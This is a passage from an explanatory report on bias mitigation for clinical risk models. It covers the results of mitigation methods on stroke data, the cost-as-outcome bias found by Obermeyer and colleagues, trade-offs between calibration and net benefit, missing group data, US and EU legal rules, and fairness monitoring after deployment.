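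Mitigation reduced the equalized odds gap in only 22.3% of runs with a single method and 26.2% of runs with a combination of methods. Some of the other runs may have left the gap unchanged, but the averages show that many made it worse.

| Average change | Synthetic, single method | Synthetic, combination | Stroke, single method | Stroke, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | −0.018 | −0.033 | +0.072 | +0.163 |
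| Selection-rate gap | −0.015 | −0.029 | +0.061 | +0.159 |
| AUROC | −0.001 | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.048 |
| Accuracy | −0.004 | −0.021 | −0.015 | −0.026 |

On the stroke data, combining methods more than doubled the average harm to fairness and reduced AUROC about four times as much as using single methods. Combinations improved equalized odds slightly more often than single methods did, but improved the selection-rate gap slightly less often, in 26.2% of runs against 27.4%. Souligne and colleagues nevertheless argue that combinations were more likely to improve both fairness measures. They also cite earlier work on breast cancer, stroke and Alzheimer's disease in which combining methods did not consistently improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

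The results probably differ from those on synthetic data for more than one reason. Real records may contain several flaws at once, or none that a given method can fix. It also matters that the development and test patients came from different states. Reweighting, for example, bases its weights on stroke rates among the development patients, which were much lower than those in the test states.

#### The best combination

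A random forest with reweighting and a balanced ensemble gave the best overall result. It cut the equalized odds gap from 0.063 to 0.014, while AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.813. Adding the reject option adjustment reduced the selection-rate gap from 0.012 to 0.006 but raised the equalized odds gap slightly, to 0.018.

The balanced ensemble seems to account for much of the combination's effect. By itself, it reduced the random forest's selection-rate gap from 0.032 to 0.012, as the combination did. Multiaccuracy boosting, also with a random forest, gave the smallest equalized odds gap of any single method and left AUROC essentially unchanged.

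The decision tree's equalized odds gap fell the most, from 1.000 to 0.308, with a combination of reweighting, a balanced ensemble and the reject option adjustment. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.653 to 0.757. Souligne and colleagues treat such results as evidence that correcting bias can also improve predictions. A simpler explanation is that an ensemble of trees usually predicts better than one tree. The ordinary random forest, also an ensemble of trees, was both fairer and more accurate than the mitigated decision tree.

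For LightGBM, the selected combination reduced the equalized odds gap only from 0.360 to 0.346 and lowered AUROC from 0.826 to 0.781. Switching to an ordinary random forest would have reduced the gap to 0.063 and lowered AUROC by only 0.002. The choice of model mattered more than mitigation for this task, so a hospital should compare several ordinary models before it tries to correct one of them.

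For neural networks, no combination consistently improved both fairness measures, although the paper's discussion section mentions them as an example of strong improvement.

#### How reliable are these gaps?

About 353 people in the test data had a stroke. If strokes were equally common in every subgroup, about 50 Black women and 50 Black men would have had one. Correctly predicting one more stroke in either subgroup would raise its TPR by about 0.02, so the best combination's improvement of 0.049 could depend on two or three patients.

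The decision tree's gap of 1.000 is even harder to explain. Under the usual definition, one subgroup had an error rate of 0% and another had 100%. That is very unlikely with 50 or more strokes in every subgroup, so some of the gaps may come from much smaller groups. Souligne and colleagues acknowledge that small subgroups make the metrics harder to interpret. They don't give confidence intervals or the TPR of each subgroup, so readers can't tell how many patients the gaps depend on, or whether the best combination caught more strokes in the worst-served subgroup or fewer in the best-served one.

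### Changing the cut-offs

Group-specific cut-offs did well in the general comparisons, and also in one health care project. HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare*, a description of a health technology conference talk, reports that the project reviewed the research and tried the most frequently cited mitigation methods. Adjusting the cut-offs worked best, significantly reducing the equal opportunity gap while maintaining the model's accuracy and the number of alerts.

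The project team wrote its own R code because the documentation for existing open-source tools was sparse and outdated. It then published the code and a guide for other health systems with limited resources. Group cut-offs are simple enough for a small team to program, unlike methods such as adversarial debiasing.

Fairlearn's hospital readmission example also uses group cut-offs, but it was made for teaching and provides little evidence about whether the cut-offs help patients. The data cover people with diabetes who spent one to 14 days in one of 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. Fairlearn's team adapted the data for a tutorial in 2021, according to OpenML, a site for sharing datasets. The outcome is whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days, and the predictors include diagnoses, diabetes drugs, earlier visits and type of insurance.

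The example shows that satisfying equalized odds exactly can mean ignoring many patients' risk scores. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, a hospital would also need each group's error rates before and after mitigation. The records are at least 18 years old, so even good results might not apply to current patients.

R users can find the same prediction problem in tidymodels' *Fair prediction of hospital readmission*, which discusses how such a model could harm patients.

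### Can the studies be compared?

The best results look similar at first:

| Study and method | Groups | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360's tutorial, reweighing | Two, by race | TPR gap | 22 points | 0.4 points |
| Park and colleagues, reweighing | Two, by race | TPR gap | 19 points | 2 points |
| Neufang and colleagues, disparate impact remover | Two, by sex | Equalized odds gap | 4 points | 0.3 points |
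| Souligne and colleagues, reweighting and balanced ensemble | Four, by race and gender | Equalized odds gap | 6 points | 1 point |

These figures can't show which method is best. The first two studies started with large gaps between two large groups, which are relatively easy to measure and reduce. Neufang and colleagues started with almost no gap. Souligne and colleagues measured gaps across four subgroups, which tend to be larger and noisier, and their row shows the best result from many attempts.

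The outcomes also differ between studies. High use of care, diagnosed depression and stroke are recorded in different ways, and a gap in true positive rate is only as reliable as those records. Even the three studies of postpartum depression test the methods on different problems.

Comparisons within a study are more useful than comparisons across studies because the patients and the outcome stay the same. In AIF360's tutorial, reweighing, a pre-processing method, kept much more of the model's accuracy than the prejudice remover did. One study found that reweighing worked better than deleting race, and another found the opposite. FairSelect's best results for a single method came from the balanced ensemble (in-processing) and multiaccuracy boosting (post-processing), but both depended on a random forest that was already reasonably fair.

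Group cut-offs have the least detailed clinical evidence of the main approaches, because the HIMSS description gives no figures. Their advantage in the general comparisons came from large datasets and good risk scores, but many hospitals have neither for their smaller groups.

Most of these results do not include calibration, even though several of the methods change the training data in ways that distort predicted risks. In a study of mitigation at several stages, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) found a trade-off among fairness, calibration and the ability to rank patients by risk, and concluded that their findings did not show that the approach was ready for clinical use. A hospital that shows clinicians a percentage risk should therefore check calibration in each group after mitigation, even if the gap in flags between groups has disappeared.

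## What do clinical uses need that the toolkits do not supply?

A toolkit takes the recorded outcome, the patient groups and the cut-off as given. In a hospital any of these can be wrong, and a model can then pass every fairness test and still work badly for some patients. Hospitals also have legal duties, need to recheck a model once it is in use, and often predict things other than a yes-or-no outcome.

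### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, where patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

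The model predicted health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its predictions of cost were fair. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they faced more barriers to getting care and had less reason to trust it. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated how sick Black patients were, even though the developers had left race out of the model.

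An invented example shows why a toolkit would miss this. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are sick. All the sick patients in group A have high costs, but only 120 of those in group B do, because the other 80 struggle to get care. In both groups, the model flags 80% of high-cost patients and 10% of everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost patients flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
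| Other patients flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 88 of 880 (10%) |
| Sick patients flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

If cost were the outcome, every toolkit would report perfect equalized odds, and a mitigation method would have nothing to correct. AIF360's medical expenditure tutorial has a similar weakness because it predicts use of care instead of illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

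| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome that the model predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients, without a fairness algorithm. The model's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data. When the manufacturer tried predicting a mix of health and cost, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

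Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 26.9%.

An analyst can repeat the main test in Fairlearn by giving MetricFrame the number of chronic conditions as the true value, race as the sensitive feature, and bands of the risk score as a control feature. If the average number of conditions differs by race within a band, the score means different things for different groups.

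The test is best run with several measures of health, because each has its own errors. A count of conditions misses undiagnosed illness, and devices can be biased too. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black people. Laboratory results can help. In the cost model's data, Black patients had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients with the same score.

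### Calibration and clinical benefit

Even with a reliable outcome, narrowing a fairness gap can make a risk score less useful. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks with penalties for group differences. They covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute, and tried each penalty at ten strengths.

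Without a penalty, predicted risks were usually close to the observed rates in every group. Penalties for violating equal opportunity or equalized odds generally worsened calibration within groups, and stronger penalties lowered AUROC for every group, with few exceptions. Demographic parity penalties had more mixed effects. In one hospital readmission model, such a penalty raised AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69.

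Pfohl and colleagues also measured how often a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above patients from other groups who don't. This matters when patients from all groups compete for the same places. The ranking mostly got worse under the penalties, though in some cases one group gained while others lost. One equal opportunity penalty, applied by sex, widened the gap it was meant to close. The researchers caution that penalties may exaggerate these trade-offs compared with methods that set a limit on the gap, as exponentiated gradient does.

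Poor calibration does the most damage when a guideline sets the cut-off. US guidelines use a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke to guide decisions about statins, with cut-offs of 7.5% and 20%. Each cut-off is meant to mark the risk at which the benefits of treatment outweigh the harms. If a model reports 7.5% for people in group B whose true risk is 10%, those in the group with true risks between 7.5% and 10% will miss a treatment that their doctor should consider under the guideline.

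Net benefit puts this reasoning into a single number. For $n$ patients and a clinically justified cut-off $t$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a cut-off of 20%, each false alarm cancels out a quarter of a correct flag. The next table applies this weighting to the levelling-down example, where each group has 100 sick and 400 well patients. It shows net benefit multiplied by the group size of 500, so the unit is one sick patient found.

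| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 − 80/4 = 60 | 70 − 120/4 = 40 |
| Equalized odds from the flags | 70 − 120/4 = 40 | 40 |
| Equalized odds from the scores, at an 80% TPR | 80 − 168/4 = 38 | 80 − 168/4 = 38 |
| Minimum TPR of 80% | 60 | 80 − 168/4 = 38 |

No adjustment improves on the original model for either group. The minimum rate, which looked best earlier, slightly reduces group B's net benefit because only 17% of the extra patients it flags are sick. That conclusion depends on 20% being the right clinical cut-off. If a false alarm cancelled out only a tenth of a correct flag, the minimum rate would raise group B's net benefit from 58 to 63. The hospital must therefore decide how heavily to weigh a false alarm against a correct flag before it can tell whether a fairness method helps either group.

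In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this on insurance records with a model for statin decisions. No fairness method consistently gave the groups more net benefit than ordinary training on everyone's data. Strong equalized odds penalties reduced net benefit for every racial and ethnic group, mainly by worsening calibration. Weak penalties did little harm and sometimes improved calibration. After the researchers adjusted the cut-offs for miscalibration, no method beat ordinary training for any group.

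They assumed that the outcome data were equally accurate for all groups and that there was enough treatment for everyone above the cut-off. Both assumptions may fail in a hospital with few nurses and patchy records. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) considers services that can't treat everyone who would benefit and so have to use a higher cut-off than the clinical ideal. Moving the cut-off closer to the ideal for the worst-served group can then raise that group's benefit, though it somewhat reduces the total benefit. This is a better reason for group-specific cut-offs than equal error rates alone.

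Error rates still matter, because a model that gives everyone in group B the group's average risk is calibrated but doesn't separate patients who will fall ill from those who won't. The readmission model in the 2020 study had a milder form of this problem. Its average calibration error was below 1 percentage point in all five racial and ethnic groups, but its AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients and at least 0.77 for three of the other groups.

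Clinicians may also want to compare missed cases directly when the harm from missing one is serious. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* examines calibration and compares error rates at a 5% risk cut-off. The cut-off is low because sensitivity is critical when doctors are watching for cancer to return. If error rates differ between groups, a hospital can look for better data on the worse-served group without forcing the rates to be equal.

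Fairlearn users can calculate net benefit for each group by writing the formula as a short function and passing it to MetricFrame. They can check calibration with scikit-learn. If a group's predicted risks are consistently too high or too low, they can fit a separate correction for that group on held-out patients.

### Missing and inaccurate group data

All of these checks require data on which group each patient belongs to. In the 2020 study by Pfohl and colleagues, 8,074,571 of the roughly 8.3 million patients came from an insurance database, and the version available to the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity. They could therefore compare racial groups for only about 3% of their patients. Even a very large dataset can lack the data needed for a basic fairness audit. This example doesn't show how often hospitals fail to record race, since the later statin study used a version of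 the same database that included it.

Their intensive care database did record race, but some groups had so few recorded outcomes that the researchers reduced the categories to "White" and "Other". This hides any gap between groups within "Other", such as Black and Asian patients.

Errors in recorded group membership usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model detects 80% of sick patients in group A and 60% in group B, but a random fifth of the sick patients recorded in each group belong to the other. The measured rates will be 76% and 64%, so a 20-point gap will look like 12 points. Missing entries can distort the result in either direction. Patients with no recorded race may be those who seldom visit, and the model may have the least data on them.

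An analyst should report results for patients with no recorded group as a separate row. If many entries are missing, methods that need the group only during training, such as reweighing or FairGBM, make more sense than group-specific cut-offs. The real remedy is to ask patients directly which group they belong to, and software cannot replace that.

### What the law allows

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that explicitly applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", from AI models to paper flowcharts. It gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule doesn't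 specify a fairness metric. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it would have covered the cost model because the model used age and sex, not because of its effect on Black patients. The general ban applies whatever the inputs are.

Federal policy has since changed. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that HHS issued that year under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal funds. The rule drops disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even unintended ones. Section 1557 builds on Title VI, so federal action against a model that does not use race but works badly for Black patients may become less likely. The provision on decision support tools is a separate regulation, and a hospital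 should ask a lawyer whether the 2024 text still applies.

The change also affects the dispute over group-specific cut-offs. Critics argue that separate cut-offs by race are discriminatory because two patients with the same score can get different care. Supporters reply that if the same score means different risks in different groups, a single cut-off treats patients with the same risk differently. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that when a diabetes screening model can't use race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients get one that would do them more harm than good on average.

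That example is a good argument for using race to make risk scores accurate, but it doesn't justify setting separate cut-offs for already calibrated scores just to equalise error rates. HHS said in 2024 that it would scrutinise race as an input more closely than age, which more often has a clinical purpose. Now that the Title VI rules no longer cover disparate impact, using race explicitly probably carries more legal risk for a hospital than leaving a gap uncorrected, whichever is better for patients.

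Hospitals also depend on vendors for information. According to *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 federal rule required developers of certified health software to tell users about a model's inputs, its performance and any steps taken to reduce bias. ONC, which issued that rule, has now issued a deregulatory one, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which lists decision support among its subjects. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final version is much less sweeping than the December 2025 proposal. A hospital would still be wise to write the disclosures it needs, including results for each group, into its vendor contract.

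Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The deletion requirement suits reweighing much better than group-specific cut-offs, which need the data permanently. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 and extending the permission to organisations that use AI systems, so older guides may be wrong on both points.

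### Checking a model after launch

Alu and colleagues point out that AIF360 and Fairlearn assess a model only at the moment somebody runs them. They propose permanently logging each prediction, the data behind it and the model version, so that a hospital could calculate fairness metrics continuously.

Their evidence is preliminary. They created 1,000 artificial patients, with a built-in difference between men and women, and audited two models trained on them. The audit found a significant gap in true positive rates for logistic regression (26 points) but not for a random forest (5.5 points, p = 0.57). They take this as a sign that the audit can distinguish systematic discrimination from chance. But with a sample this small, the audit could easily miss a real gap of 5.5 points.

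A hospital can get much of the benefit by saving its predictions and running the same Fairlearn or Aequitas script on a schedule. It can check selection rates immediately, but true positive rates only once outcomes are known. If group B has 30 sick patients a month and the model flags about 70% of them, the monthly figure has a margin of error of 16 percentage points, which falls to about 5 over a year. Monthly alerts would therefore be mostly noise, and annual ones could leave a real problem in place for months. A sensible compromise is to review a rolling 12 months of data every quarter. Because extra care can prevent the predicted illness, the analyst may also need counterfactual error rates.

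### Survival times and quantities

Many clinical models predict risk over several years, and some patients leave the records before the period ends. An analyst who assumes they stayed healthy will underestimate the risk, especially in a group whose members often change insurer. Pfohl and colleagues handled this in the statin study by giving extra weight to people with complete information. Someone who had a 50% chance of remaining in the records that long counts as two people. The standard metrics in the four toolkits don't calculate these weights, but an analyst can estimate them with survival analysis software and pass them to Fairlearn's metrics as sample weights.

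fairMLHealth, a Python library for health care models, offers some ready-made measures for quantities such as length of stay. Allen's *Healthcare-specific tools for bias analysis* explains how to use it. The library compares groups by average prediction and by mean absolute error, the average size of the model's mistakes. Neither shows whether the model is wrong in the same direction for both groups. A model that overestimates every stay in group A by a day and underestimates every stay in group B by a day has the same mean absolute error for both. The analyst should also compare the average signed error, which MetricFrame can calculate.

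For yes-or-no predictions, fairMLHealth mainly adds a way to present results. It prints each group's rates beside the fairness metrics and highlights values outside a "fair" range, which is 0.8 to 1.2 for ratios and −0.1 to 0.1 for differences. Allen recommends reading both ratios and differences, because ratios exaggerate gaps between small numbers. Differences can understate those gaps. If a model flags 6% of one group and 1% of another for extra care, the difference of 0.05 is within the "fair" range, although people in the first group are six times as likely to get that care.

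The guide also suggests that a team make a table of the benefit or harm of each kind of correct and incorrect prediction, and how much each matters to patients, clinicians and the community. The table provides the inputs to the net benefit formula, and a hospital can draw it up without software.
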